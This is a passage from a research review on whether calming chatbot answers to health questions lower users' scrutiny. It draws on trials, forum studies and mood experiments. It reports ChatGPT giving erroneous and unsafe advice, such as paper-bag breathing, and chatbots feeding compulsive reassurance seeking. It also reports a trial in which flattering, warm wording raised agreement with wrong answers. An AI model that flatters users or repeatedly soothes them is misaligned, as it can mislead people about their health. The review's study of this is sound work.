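Senior urologists who later reviewed the transcripts also found three errors in ChatGPT's answers and none in those of Ernie Bot or the urologists who had answered patients' questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and patients asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions, which gave it more chances to make errors. Still, the only chatbot with errors was also the more calming of the two and gave the most empathic answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether patients noticed the errors.

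A second trial found that adding ChatGPT to a surgeon's explanation lowered patients' anxiety. Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, randomised 60 patients awaiting a knee replacement, of whom 55 completed the study. Both groups started at about 13.5 on a standard hospital anxiety scale. After the consent discussion, the ChatGPT group averaged 10.5 and the other group 12.8. Five days after surgery, the averages were 8.3 and 10.7.

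A physician listened to each patient's question and shortened it to 20 words or fewer, staff typed it into ChatGPT, and the physician checked and interpreted the answer. The trial therefore compared a doctor using ChatGPT with a doctor using the department's own materials. It provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot alone, with nobody to filter out its mistakes. Patients also knew which group they were in, and the novelty of ChatGPT may have impressed some of them, since the trial took place in the spring and summer of 2023.

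*Evaluating the effectiveness of an artificial intelligence–based chatbot for reducing dental anxiety* (2026) found a similar result in dental patients, who were less anxious about coming treatment after using a chatbot. Its design was weaker, however, because it compared the same people before and after and had no control group.

All of these patients had a diagnosis, a known procedure ahead of them and a team looking after them. Much of their fear concerned what would happen next, which a chatbot can explain well. Someone with an unexplained ache is afraid of what it might be, and a chatbot cannot examine her. The surgical trials make it likely that the first link in the chain often holds, but they did not test symptom questions.

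A drop in anxiety after one conversation also does not mean that a person becomes less anxious in general. A meta-analysis from November 2026, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined eight trials with 1,161 people and found practically no effect on anxiety at the end of treatment (0.03 of a standard deviation). An earlier meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, covered 18 trials in adolescents and young adults and found a modest reduction of 0.37 of a standard deviation, although the results varied a great deal between trials. These chatbots deliver therapy or support and do not answer questions about symptoms, but their mixed results are a reason not to assume that repeated short-term relief makes a person less anxious in general.

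### The cycle of reassurance seeking

For some people, repeated relief may do the reverse. In 1986 Paul Salkovskis, a clinical psychologist, and Hilary Warwick, a psychiatrist, proposed an explanation for why severe health anxiety persists even when doctors keep finding nothing wrong. In their theory, as *Health anxiety and healthcare costs in Japanese individuals* summarises it, people with severe health anxiety have a lasting tendency to misread ordinary sensations and medical information as signs of serious illness. They cope by doing things that feel protective, such as checking their bodies, having repeated tests and asking others for reassurance. Psychologists call these *safety behaviours*, and in this theory they keep the anxiety going.

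Suppose the woman with the sore knee from the first section had severe health anxiety. She feels a twinge in her calf and fears a clot. She asks the chatbot, which explains why a clot is unlikely, and her fear drops. Half an hour later she wonders whether she described the pain properly, or notices that her calf feels warm, so she asks again. Each round teaches her that asking brings relief, which makes her quicker to ask the next time. It also seems to confirm that she needed to ask about the twinge. Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026), in *Can I Trust My Body?*, add that repeated checking tends to make people less confident that the threat has passed. She may therefore be less sure after the tenth answer than after the first, even if all ten were correct.

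People with cyberchondria keep searching for health information online even though it makes them more distressed. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, a systematic review, describes the view that such searching is a new form of reassurance seeking, which people once did by reading medical books or visiting a doctor. A treatment trial by Newby and McElroy offers some support. They gave people with health anxiety online therapy that included cutting down on their searches. Cyberchondria fell more than in an active control group, and this reduction partly accounted for the fall in health anxiety. If searching were only a symptom of the anxiety, reducing it should not have helped. However, the therapy had other components, so the trial does not isolate the effect of searching less.

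*Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms* (Eichenberg and Schott, 2019) reports a survey of 471 users of German-language health forums. Of those with symptoms of hypochondria (an older name for severe health anxiety), 76% had looked up symptoms more than ten times in the past year, compared with 36% of the rest. Yet the two groups gave most online services similar ratings for relieving anxiety. The cycle of relief and repeated searching would explain both findings if the anxious group's relief wore off sooner, but that group may also simply have had more symptoms to look up.

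Chatbots could reduce cyberchondria but increase reassurance seeking. A web search often turns up serious diseases that the person had not thought of, which can make her more afraid as she clicks. A chatbot that gives one proportionate explanation avoids much of that, as Ding and Wang's interviewees described. But relief reinforces reassurance seeking, so a source that relieves fear more reliably than Google might lead people to seek reassurance more often. People can also ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly and at any hour, whereas friends get tired of answering.

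Claims about how chatbot answers change health anxiety and later checking are still mostly theoretical. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (October 2026) concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria. The existing evidence about repeated asking comes from people who already had a problem with reassurance.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

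Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and repeated behaviour meant to reduce the distress (compulsions). About 2.3% of people in the United States have it at some point in their lives. Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. Clinicians call it *accommodation* when relatives provide that reassurance. The relatives mean well, but accommodation tends to make the disorder worse.

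For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts that mentioned AI or ChatGPT in an OCD forum on Reddit. In 35 of them, people described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that others would accuse them of cheating with it. In 31, they described compulsions that involved AI, and 38 contained other discussion. Some posts fell into more than one group. The three kinds of compulsion were asking for reassurance, confessing, and having the chatbot make decisions. One person kept asking about a possible pregnancy. Many posters recognised the behaviour as a compulsion and asked the forum how to stop.

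Several posts suggest that chatbots had replaced relatives and friends as a source of reassurance. One person now took their questions to ChatGPT instead of friends, and supposed the friends thought the OCD had improved because the questions had stopped. This matters because friends who keep hearing the same question will usually point it out. Another person wrote that Google also gives reassurance but is less specific than ChatGPT, which made ChatGPT harder to give up. The chatbots behaved inconsistently. In one case ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, and in another a chatbot had encouraged the compulsions.

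The figure of 31 out of 100 is not an estimate of how many people with OCD use chatbots compulsively. Barkhuff searched for posts about AI, took those that Reddit ranked as most relevant, and was the only person to code them. The diagnoses are self-reported. People who find a chatbot helpful also have less reason to post about it, though a few did say that it got them out of a spiral. The posts do show that some people use chatbots compulsively and how they experience it, which is what Barkhuff set out to show.

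This could have happened even if every answer the posters received was correct. A chatbot may do harm by telling someone for the twentieth time that she is very unlikely to be pregnant, even when that is true. Checking the facts in each answer would not reveal this harm.

### Three years of panic attacks

The closest record of what someone does after a reassuring answer comes from one man's study of himself. Pan, a researcher in human-computer interaction, has panic disorder, which causes sudden attacks of fear with symptoms such as a racing heart and breathlessness. Two colleagues advised him on the study's design, and he reconstructed 43 episodes between July 2023 and June 2026 from diaries, health records, 87 ChatGPT conversations and the accounts of people close to him. He had used ChatGPT in 31 of the episodes.

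In one, he felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and asked ChatGPT whether he was safe. It replied that the reading was raised but was not an emergency on its own. He measured again and got nearly 160. ChatGPT advised him not to keep measuring just to see the number fall. After half an hour the monitor showed 125/79, and he reported that the reading was "finally" normal. He then said he had measured more than 30 times in that half hour, and ChatGPT told him to stop. The record doesn't show whether he did.

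The first answer in this case was reasonable, and afterward he did a great deal of checking, but of his body rather than of whether ChatGPT was right. In a calmer period in January 2026, ChatGPT gave him a rule, based on the next two to three days, for when he could stop monitoring his blood pressure. He then asked whether his blood pressure was stable now, and ChatGPT said yes and offered another set of criteria.

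Other answers had a more lasting effect. During an earlier attack, his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood and can cause tingling on both sides of the body. He was calmer when the sensation returned, and he does not recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. Coia and Morley's model predicts this effect for cognitive reassurance, because he had learned something he could use the next time without asking.

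When ChatGPT told him in that conversation that his numbness was not typical of a stroke, it also mentioned breathing into a paper bag as an older first-aid method. Pan and colleagues label this unsafe and note that it conflicts with current guidance. The published extract ends with that reply, so it does not show whether he questioned the suggestion, but the surrounding explanation helped him for a long time.

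ChatGPT could also start a new worry. During another attack, he told it that he had taken a prescribed sedative, and it listed the drug's serious reactions and warning signs. His panic had begun to ease, but now he was afraid of the medicine. Another patient may need that same warning, which is part of why such answers are difficult to write.

Over three years, Pan came to trust ChatGPT more than search results and felt less caught in the cycle of searching and comparing symptoms. He also phoned friends and family much less during attacks. Full attacks became rarer, but he was seeing a counsellor every month and taking medication for much of the time, so we can't tell how much ChatGPT contributed. He is also an unusual patient, with research training and a doctor's diagnosis that made "this is probably panic" a good guess. His psychiatrist warned that anyone recommending such support to others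 would need to consider age and other conditions, especially heart disease. Pan coded all the material himself because his co-authors did not inspect the private conversations.

### How long the relief lasts and what people do next

Zhang and colleagues provide the best figures on how long relief lasts, but these cover less than a day. In the nine hours between the first measurement after the session and the one shortly before surgery, patients who had used ChatGPT lost about half of their initial relief, while those who had spoken to a urologist lost about a fifth. Anxiety was bound to rise in both groups as the operation approached, but the urologists' patients stayed calmer. In Gan and colleagues' trial, anxiety was lower five days after a knee replacement, which suggests that relief can last longer, at least when a doctor interprets the answers. Neither trial followed people who had asked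 about an unexplained symptom.

Asking again is common, at least with web search. Eichenberg and Schott report that White and Horvitz found more than 60% of survey respondents had searched for the same health concern in several sessions. In a separate analysis of search logs over 11 months, 13.5% of users entered exactly the same health terms more than once. The log figure misses anyone who reworded the question. Neither figure distinguishes people seeking reassurance again from those who have a new test result or have started to doubt the first answer.

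Some chatbot users verify the answers they get. One patient in Cao and colleagues' study was wary of relying on a single chatbot and compared several. Another asked a chatbot about a treatment her doctor had recommended, got the answer that one round was enough, and confirmed this with the doctor at a later visit. Comparing chatbots is a weaker check than asking a clinician because different chatbots may repeat the same mistake.

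Many people go on to see a doctor, including some who feel calmer. The review of web searching cites an interview study of people who had visited the website of NHS Direct, a former British health advice service, for reassurance about symptoms. Most still sought medical help afterwards, though sometimes with less urgency and anxiety. Apostol and colleagues cite evidence that people with more severe cyberchondria make more visits to family doctors, specialists and emergency departments, even after accounting for their general health anxiety. The danger for them is consulting too often, though a doctor who has seen them many times may eventually stop taking new symptoms seriously.

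Researchers know much less about people who feel reassured and stop looking, though these people are most at risk if the reassurance was false. The usual ways of recruiting participants tend to miss them. A survey in a clinic waiting room reaches only people who came to the clinic. Ding and Wang accepted survey respondents only if they had seen a health professional in the previous six months, though not necessarily about the same problem. An OCD forum attracts people who cannot stop asking. A man who asked a chatbot about his indigestion, felt better and thought no more about it would probably not appear in any of these studies unless he later became ill.

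## Whether feeling calmer makes people examine an answer less

Coia and Morley proposed that comfort makes people take in less. The closest tests of this idea are laboratory experiments in which psychologists change people's moods and then ask them to judge arguments, suspects or advice.

### The case that relief lowers scrutiny

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anxiety is a signal that something is wrong and still unsolved.
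2. People who get such a signal think more carefully about the information in front of them.
3. Relief switches the signal off.
4. So relief makes people think less carefully.

The idea that feeling calmer makes people examine an answer less draws on the psychologist Norbert Schwarz's *feelings-as-information* theory, which holds that people treat their feelings as evidence about their situation. On this account, people who feel bad conclude that there is a problem and pay attention to the details, while people who feel fine see no need to. The psychologist Joseph Forgas similarly suggests in *Affect and Gullibility* that a bad mood may act as an unconscious warning and make people more cautious.

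*The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* applies the theory to spotting liars. It predicts that sad people will concentrate on what a speaker says and happy people on nonverbal cues, so sad people should be better at identifying both true and false messages. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a nonverbal cue is its tone. If the theory carries over to chatbots, the woman with the sore knee would judge the answer by its content while she was worried and by its tone once she felt better.

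Premise 2, that feeling calmer makes people examine an answer less, is the most doubtful, because much of the evidence for it comes from studies of sad people, and sadness and anxiety may have different effects.

### Mood and careful reading

Researchers often measure scrutiny by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones. Careful readers should find the weak arguments less persuasive, while careless readers will find both about equally persuasive. In *Mood and persuasion* (1990), Bless and colleagues used this method in two experiments with 162 female students, whom they put in a happy or sad mood. In the first experiment, the students received a message that contradicted their views. Sad students changed their minds only if the arguments were strong. Happy students found strong and weak arguments equally persuasive, unless the researchers told them to pay attention to the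 content. Apparently, the happy students could still examine the message but were less inclined to.

In the second experiment, some students did another task while they received the message. Sad students who did this task were no more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, which suggests that telling the two apart had taken effort. The extra task made no difference to happy students, presumably because they hadn't been making that effort.

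The result makes it harder to extend the argument to anxiety, because fear can also distract people. If worry about a clot distracts the woman as the extra task distracted the sad students, she may read the answer no more carefully than a happy person would.

In *On being happy and gullible* (2008), Forgas and East showed people films that raised or lowered their mood, then interviews with people who denied a theft, some of them truthfully. Negative mood increased scepticism and improved the detection of deception, and positive mood reduced both. Scepticism alone would be a dubious benefit, because a user who disbelieved everything would reject the chatbot's list of danger signs along with its advice about ibuprofen. The improvement in detection is more relevant, but it may not apply to chatbots. A liar's manner may reveal the lie, whereas a chatbot can recommend ibuprofen in the same tone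 as gentle exercise.

Forgas's review *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics* reports the same pattern in several other tasks, such as judging whether claims are true, resisting misleading information and seeing meaning in random material. The tasks vary widely, but many of the experiments come from his own laboratory. In a separate experiment, 208 people tried to detect deception by friends or strangers, and happy interviewers again did worse than sad ones.

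In a related study from 1998, Forgas reported that happy people are more likely to attribute someone's behavior to character when circumstances explain it. Stalder and Cook tried to replicate this with a different task and found the effect only among participants who were already having a good day. They also warned that the usual task might reveal the expected answer, and that happy people might be especially likely to give it. If so, some of the apparent gullibility in these experiments could come from a wish to please the experimenter.

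### Feeling certain

Tiedens and Linton, in *Judgment under Emotional Uncertainty* (2001), argue that an emotion's effect on judgment depends on whether it involves certainty, not only on whether it is pleasant. Happiness and disgust both involve certainty, while worry does not. In their first study, people who had been feeling happy or disgusted were more certain about unrelated predictions. In later experiments, people feeling emotions that involve certainty relied more on the expertise of a message's source and paid less attention to the quality of its arguments. These findings support premise 2 better than the work on sadness does, because they cover uncertain emotions such as worry.

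*Influences of Happy, Sad and Angry Moods* describes an experiment in which 64 people saw strong or weak arguments for adding fluoride to drinking water. Argument quality influenced angry people most and happy people least, with sad people in between. This conflicts with the theory, which predicts that anger should also make people careless because angry people tend to feel certain. However, with only about 11 people for each combination of mood and argument strength, the ordering could easily be chance.

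A larger replication tested a related theory, that each emotion inclines people to see future events in a particular way. In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated three well-known experiments in a preregistered study of 780 Americans. The results supported the theory for people's optimism about risk in general, about positive events and about ambiguous events, but not for negative events, such as illness, or for willingness to take risks. The study measured judgements of risk, not careful reading, so it doesn't refute Tiedens and Linton, but it does suggest caution about using someone's emotion to predict how they will treat medical advice.

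### Anxiety and advice

The opposing evidence that appears strongest is about anxiety itself. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported eight experiments with 979 participants in total. Brooks's dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), includes the full paper as a chapter.

In the first experiment, 102 students guessed strangers' weights from photographs, then watched either a clip of a mountaineering accident or one about fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Before guessing again, they could ask to see another participant's estimates. Of those who had watched the accident, 90% asked, compared with 72% of those who had watched the fish. The researchers measured how far people then moved towards the advice:

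weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kilos, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the neutral group. The advice was within 5% of the correct answer, so relying on it was sensible. In a later experiment comparing anxiety with anger, angry people gave advice less weight than neutral people did, so an unpleasant feeling is not enough to make people rely on advice.

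Four more experiments tested whether anxious people could tell good advice from bad. In most of them, participants wrote about a very anxious experience or an ordinary evening, then estimated how much money was in jars of coins. The table shows results from three of these experiments. In each pair, the result for the better advice or adviser comes first.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Neutral group | Anxious group |
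| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5a, 103 adults | Rated quality of reasonable and unreasonable advice, out of 7 | 5.44 and 3.86 | 5.56 and 5.29 |
| 5c, 118 students | Weight given to advisers who had been right 80% or 50% of the time | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.56 and 0.60 |
| 6, 139 students | Weight given to advisers without and with a conflict of interest | 0.34 and 0.15 | 0.58 and 0.61 |

Participants in a neutral state gave less weight to the worse advice or adviser, while anxious participants hardly did so. Experiment 5b, with 189 students, had results in the same direction. The conclusion depends on whether anxious people distinguished less between good and bad advice or advisers than neutral people did. The statistical evidence for that difference was clear in Experiments 5a and 5c but borderline in 5b and 6.

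Gino and colleagues attribute this to low self-confidence. Anxious people doubt their own judgement, so a wider range of answers seems reasonable to them. Anxiety also slowed people down when they had to name the colour of a word that spelled a different colour, but their reliance on advice was explained by low confidence and not by this slowing. The evidence about confidence is inconsistent in the dissertation's version of Experiment 3, where the text describes anxious people as less confident but the printed averages show them as more confident.

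A bigger problem is that the data may be unreliable. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported that Harvard had revoked Gino's tenure after allegations of research misconduct and an internal investigation. She denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). The Many Co-Authors project asked her 143 co-authors where their shared data came from, and it publishes their answers without vetting them. In the entry for the anxiety paper, both Brooks and Schweitzer say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for Experiments 1, 2, 3, 5b and 6. They do not know whether she was involved in the other three, which include the two with the clearest results on discernment. Neither has the data to reproduce any of the results.

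The findings may still be true, but they deserve much less weight than eight consistent experiments normally would. An independent laboratory study of forecasting supports part of the claim. Anxious people again relied more on advice than people in a neutral state did, but the effect of anxiety on their ability to judge the quality of the advice varied.

Some health research also suggests that fear makes it harder to process information carefully. *Emotional Certainty and Health Communications*, a dissertation, presents evidence from three studies that emotions involving uncertainty impede processing when a health threat is highly relevant to the person. The woman is in roughly this situation, and the result contradicts what Tiedens and Linton would predict for her. In the extreme case of a panic attack, Pan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice could be difficult to use.

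### What the rival accounts predict for the woman with the sore knee

On the *warning* account, relief removes her reason to read carefully, while on the *confidence* account it restores her trust in her own judgement. The table shows what each account predicts if the answer calms her before she reaches the line about ibuprofen.

| Her situation | Warning account | Confidence account |
| --- | --- | --- |
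| She half-remembers her leaflet's warning about painkillers | Less likely to question the line | More likely to question the line |
| She has never heard of the interaction | Misses the error, calm or not | Misses the error, calm or not |
| She could ring a pharmacist | Less likely to ring | Less likely to ring |

The accounts differ on whether feeling calmer helps or hinders her in noticing the error, but only if she knows enough to notice it. Suppose she vaguely remembers the leaflet. If she is anxious, she might assume the chatbot knows better, whereas if she is calmer, she might trust her memory. But anxiety might also make her read closely enough for "ibuprofen" to remind her of the leaflet, while if she is calmer, she might miss the word because she is already thinking about going to bed.

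Both views of anxiety imply that calm reduces verification. If anxiety is a warning, calming the woman removes a reason to ring the pharmacist. If anxiety makes people doubt themselves and look for advice, calming her has the same effect, as the 90% and 72% in the mountaineering experiment suggest. The case that calm reduces verification is therefore stronger than the case that it reduces error detection, but it is still indirect. The students were asking for advice when they had none, while the woman would be asking for a second opinion on advice she already has. Even if she were frightened, she might ring only about the clot, though a good pharmacist would probably ask what she was taking.

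If the confidence account is right and calm people give all advice less weight, they will also give less weight to good advice, such as the chatbot's list of danger signs. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) found that being more receptive to advice made people's judgements more accurate. The same caution applies to this study, since Gino is its first author.

### What kind of feeling relief is

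None of these experiments frightened people about their health and then calmed them with an answer. Bless and colleagues compared happy students with sad ones. Gino and colleagues compared anxious students with neutral ones, who had watched fish and had not been made anxious first. Which result applies to the woman depends partly on whether her relief is more like the happiness in the first study or the neutral state in the second.

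If relief resembles happiness, the experiments on mood suggest that a reassured user will read less carefully. This seems plausible for the first few minutes after a real scare, but less so for someone whose mild concern has eased. If relief is only the absence of fear, the neutral group is the better comparison, and the user should judge advice better than she did while afraid.

If relief resembles certainty, how the answer calms her matters. "I don't think you should worry" leaves her not knowing what is wrong with her knee, while an explanation that the joint is worn settles the question. Tiedens and Linton's theory therefore implies that good cognitive reassurance could reduce scrutiny more than kind words do, even though it is better for patients in other respects. An explanation that also said what would change the diagnosis might reduce scrutiny less, because it would leave some uncertainty.

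A frightened person who has just been told that she is fine may also feel grateful. Gino and Schweitzer reported that people who felt grateful for an unrelated reason were more trusting and more receptive to advice than people in a neutral state. Of the states in these experiments, gratitude is perhaps the closest to what she feels towards whoever reassured her, so it is unfortunate that the evidence comes from this paper.

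In most of these studies, the feeling had nothing to do with the judgement. Experimenters choose films and essays for this reason. A mountaineering accident, for example, gives nobody a rational ground for changing a guess about a stranger's weight. The woman's feelings, however, are about her own leg, and the answer she is judging changed them. Feelings about the source may work differently. Avetisyan (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, asked people how they would feel in automated vehicles that did or did not make errors, and found that anxious and hostile feelings went with lower trust. Fear of a machine is a reason to distrust it, but a woman who is afraid of a clot may have reason to cling to whatever offers help.

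The warning and confidence accounts could both be right at different levels of fear. Some reassurance might help someone close to panic read better, while a lot of it might make someone slightly uneasy read worse. That would fit the distraction result, the difficulty of using advice during panic and the carelessness of happy students. But it would also fit almost any other set of results, and no experiment here compared enough levels of fear to test it.

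### Where an anxious reader looks

Even if anxiety makes people read closely, they may not read every line closely. The woman is afraid of a clot, so she will probably go over the danger signs several times and check her calf against each of them. Her fear may never draw her attention to the ibuprofen line, which offers help and contains no threat that she can recognise. In that case, calming her would make her check the answer less carefully, but she would have missed the error anyway.

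Uncertain wording may also draw anxious readers' attention. Morriss, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional bias to uncertainty-based information*, suggest that people prone to negative emotions may pay more attention to information about uncertainty even when there is no direct threat. If this applies to whole answers, an anxious reader might dwell on the honest "usually" in "usually comes from wear in the joint" and pass over a plainly worded but wrong instruction to take ibuprofen with food.

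Anxiety should help users most in catching errors that sound alarming, such as an exaggerated risk, unless fear makes them accept the error at once. It should help least with errors that sound comforting or practical. An experiment that included only one kind of error could easily produce misleading results about anxiety in general.

### The missing test

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how anxious users were and then whether they detected or verified errors in an AI's answer, which is the central gap in the evidence. The support for the claim that chatbots make people less vigilant by calming them therefore comes from experiments on other topics, namely fluoride, suspected thieves and jars of coins.

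Several recent studies measure either how calm people feel or how carefully they examine an answer, but not both. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* measured state anxiety in patients who used ChatGPT under a doctor's supervision before consenting to treatment. Anxiety was unrelated to how satisfied they were with being informed or how much they wanted a physician present. Both outcomes are attitudes, so they don't show whether patients noticed errors.

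*Effects of Information Source Characteristics on Trust and Health Information Behaviours* comes closer to measuring verification. Participants imagined having a persistent cough and chest pain, read a health post on a simulated Chinese search engine, health app or social network, and reported whether they intended to verify it. The researchers compared people with high and low cyberchondria. But cyberchondria is a lasting tendency rather than a momentary state, the symptoms were imaginary, and the posts did not come from a chatbot.

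Research on AI errors has the opposite limitation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) tracked how users behaved when a chatbot's responses contained planted misinformation. Users who relied least on the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified a response, while those who relied on it most kept going back to the chatbot's responses. These behaviours are good measures of vigilance that a study of anxious users could adopt. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured both verification and agreement, and found that the main predictors of reliance were prior trust in chatbots and the perceived difficulty of the question. It also found that warm wording nudged users towards agreement, which could happen whether or not their anxiety changed.

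*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier experiments on how people respond to AI errors. These experiments varied what users saw, such as explanations, sources, disclaimers and politeness, rather than how users felt.

Researchers have already proposed most of the measurements needed to study this question, but for separate uses of AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions when people use AI to find information, and adding mood, stress or anxiety scales when they use it for emotional support or personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot late at night whether her knee pain is a clot is seeking both information and emotional support.

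## Warm wording and agreement with wrong answers

Warm wording can occur without calming the reader, and vice versa. "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening, please go to hospital now" is warm but would alarm almost anyone. "Knee pain that eases with rest is rarely a clot" is impersonal, yet it might let the woman with the sore knee go to sleep. Experiments that change only the wording of an answer can therefore show whether warmth makes people less critical, but not whether relief does.

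It is harder than it looks to change only the warmth of an answer, because kind sentences often contain facts. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), Australians judged the empathy of two health summaries mainly by their tone, narrative voice and choice of words, and less by their clinical content, which suggests that a writer could make an answer warmer without changing the facts. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* kept the medical information the same in both versions of a chatbot's replies and added kind lines to the empathic version. However, one of those lines, "This is quite common, and your concern is understandable", makes a reassuring medical claim with the words "quite common".

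Ordinary chatbot answers mix the two even more. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to patients' questions in an online forum. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation and more praise for seeking help, but also more biomedical information. Readers trusted ChatGPT's replies more, which could be due to the warmer wording or the extra information.

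### The trivia experiment

The most informative test of warmth avoids this problem by using trivia. For *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and links to sources. The chatbot's answers were correct for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. On the mirror question, some people saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw Asian elephants.

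The researchers also randomly assigned each person either a neutral or a warm chatbot throughout. They had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, so the content stayed the same. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button to search Google, or use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they opened, which measures verification better than asking people afterwards whether they checked. After each question, participants also had to say which answer the chatbot had given, so the researchers could tell who was paying attention.

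The warm chatbot received a warmth rating of 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.78, so the experiment in effect compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

The table compares the warm group with the neutral group using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the warm group had twice the odds of doing something, and 1 means no difference. Each ratio is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient in the researchers' model, so a coefficient of 0.72 gives 2.05. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

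| What participants did | Coefficient | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 (1.08 to 3.92) | .030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.93 (0.97 to 3.84) | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all answers | 0.47 | 1.60 (0.94 to 2.72) | .077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.35) | .347 |
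| Answered correctly, all answers | 0.18 | 1.20 (0.89 to 1.61) | .225 |
| Opened a non-AI page | −0.59 | 0.55 (0.10 to 3.11) | .502 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | 1.27 (0.28 to 5.75) | .751 |

Only the first result is statistically significant. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, but the effect would still be large if it is real. Under the statistical model, a typical participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong would agree with a wrong answer about 35% of the time in the neutral group and 53% in the warm group.

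Agreement with wrong answers rose, but accuracy on the same questions did not clearly fall. Some participants persuaded by the warm wording would perhaps have been wrong anyway, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong ones. The interval for accuracy is also wide enough to include a substantial drop.

The result for verification is even less certain. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth did not predict any checking behaviour, but the interval for opening a non-AI page runs from a tenth of the odds to three times the odds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in verification.

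### Whether warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warm wording increased agreement specifically when the chatbot gave incorrect information. They suggest that participants who found conflicting sources became uncertain, and that the warmth then made them more likely to side with the chatbot without their noticing.

The results don't support the claim that warmth has this effect "specifically" when the chatbot is wrong. The coefficient was 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, a difference much smaller than the standard error of either (0.33 and 0.35). The effect was statistically significant for wrong answers and narrowly missed significance for right ones, but this is not evidence that the two effects differ. The researchers would have needed to test whether warmth's effect depended on the chatbot's correctness, and they did not report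 such a test.

The original hypothesis was that warmth increases agreement in general. The most direct test, which uses all the answers together, was not significant (p = .077). The combined coefficient is lower than both of the separate ones, which can happen because a combined logistic model does not simply average the coefficients of separate models. The data are consistent with warmth especially increasing agreement with wrong answers, but they fit a general rise in agreement at least as well, and it remains quite possible that warmth has no effect.

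It matters whether warmth makes users agree more with all answers or only with wrong ones. Suppose it makes them accept ten more answers in every hundred, regardless of quality, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time. Users would then accept 9.5 more correct answers and 0.5 more wrong ones. Whether they benefit overall depends on what the wrong answers are about, since recommending one unsafe painkiller could do more harm than a lot of sound advice about stretching does good. If warmth only increased agreement with wrong answers, there would be no benefit to weigh against the harm.

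The explanation about conflicting sources is plausible but untested. If it is right, warmth should mostly affect people who looked elsewhere and found a different answer, because those who opened no other page had no conflict to resolve. The published models do not compare these two groups. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth, and four of those held it against the chatbot. One complained that it was often wrong despite being so cheerful. Warmth may have influenced the others without their knowledge, but they would also not have mentioned it if it had no influence on them.

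Another problem is that the statistical models adjust for participants' trust in chatbots, their confidence in their own answers and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants reported all of these after seeing the chatbot's answers, so the warm wording may have changed them. If it did, adjusting for them would hide or distort part of its effect. A simple comparison of agreement between the two randomised groups would be easier to interpret.

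### Who checks and who doesn't

The experiment's clearest result is that most participants had a consistent habit of either checking answers or not. Of the 199, 82 opened non-AI pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. The question they were answering made almost no difference to whether they checked. They also did not check more when the chatbot was wrong (coefficient 0.02, p = .922), so most checking was evidently not a response to something suspicious in the answer.

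In their written comments, 115 people said that they check under certain conditions, for example when an answer sounds wrong. A survey about checking would therefore suggest far more case-by-case judgement than the logs do.

Trust was the best predictor of who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open non-AI pages or consult another AI, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that people already had, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, after seeing a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Those who checked everything had the best chance of discovering the errors, and may have trusted chatbots less as a result. Trust probably does reduce checking, but this experiment cannot separate that effect from checking reducing trust.

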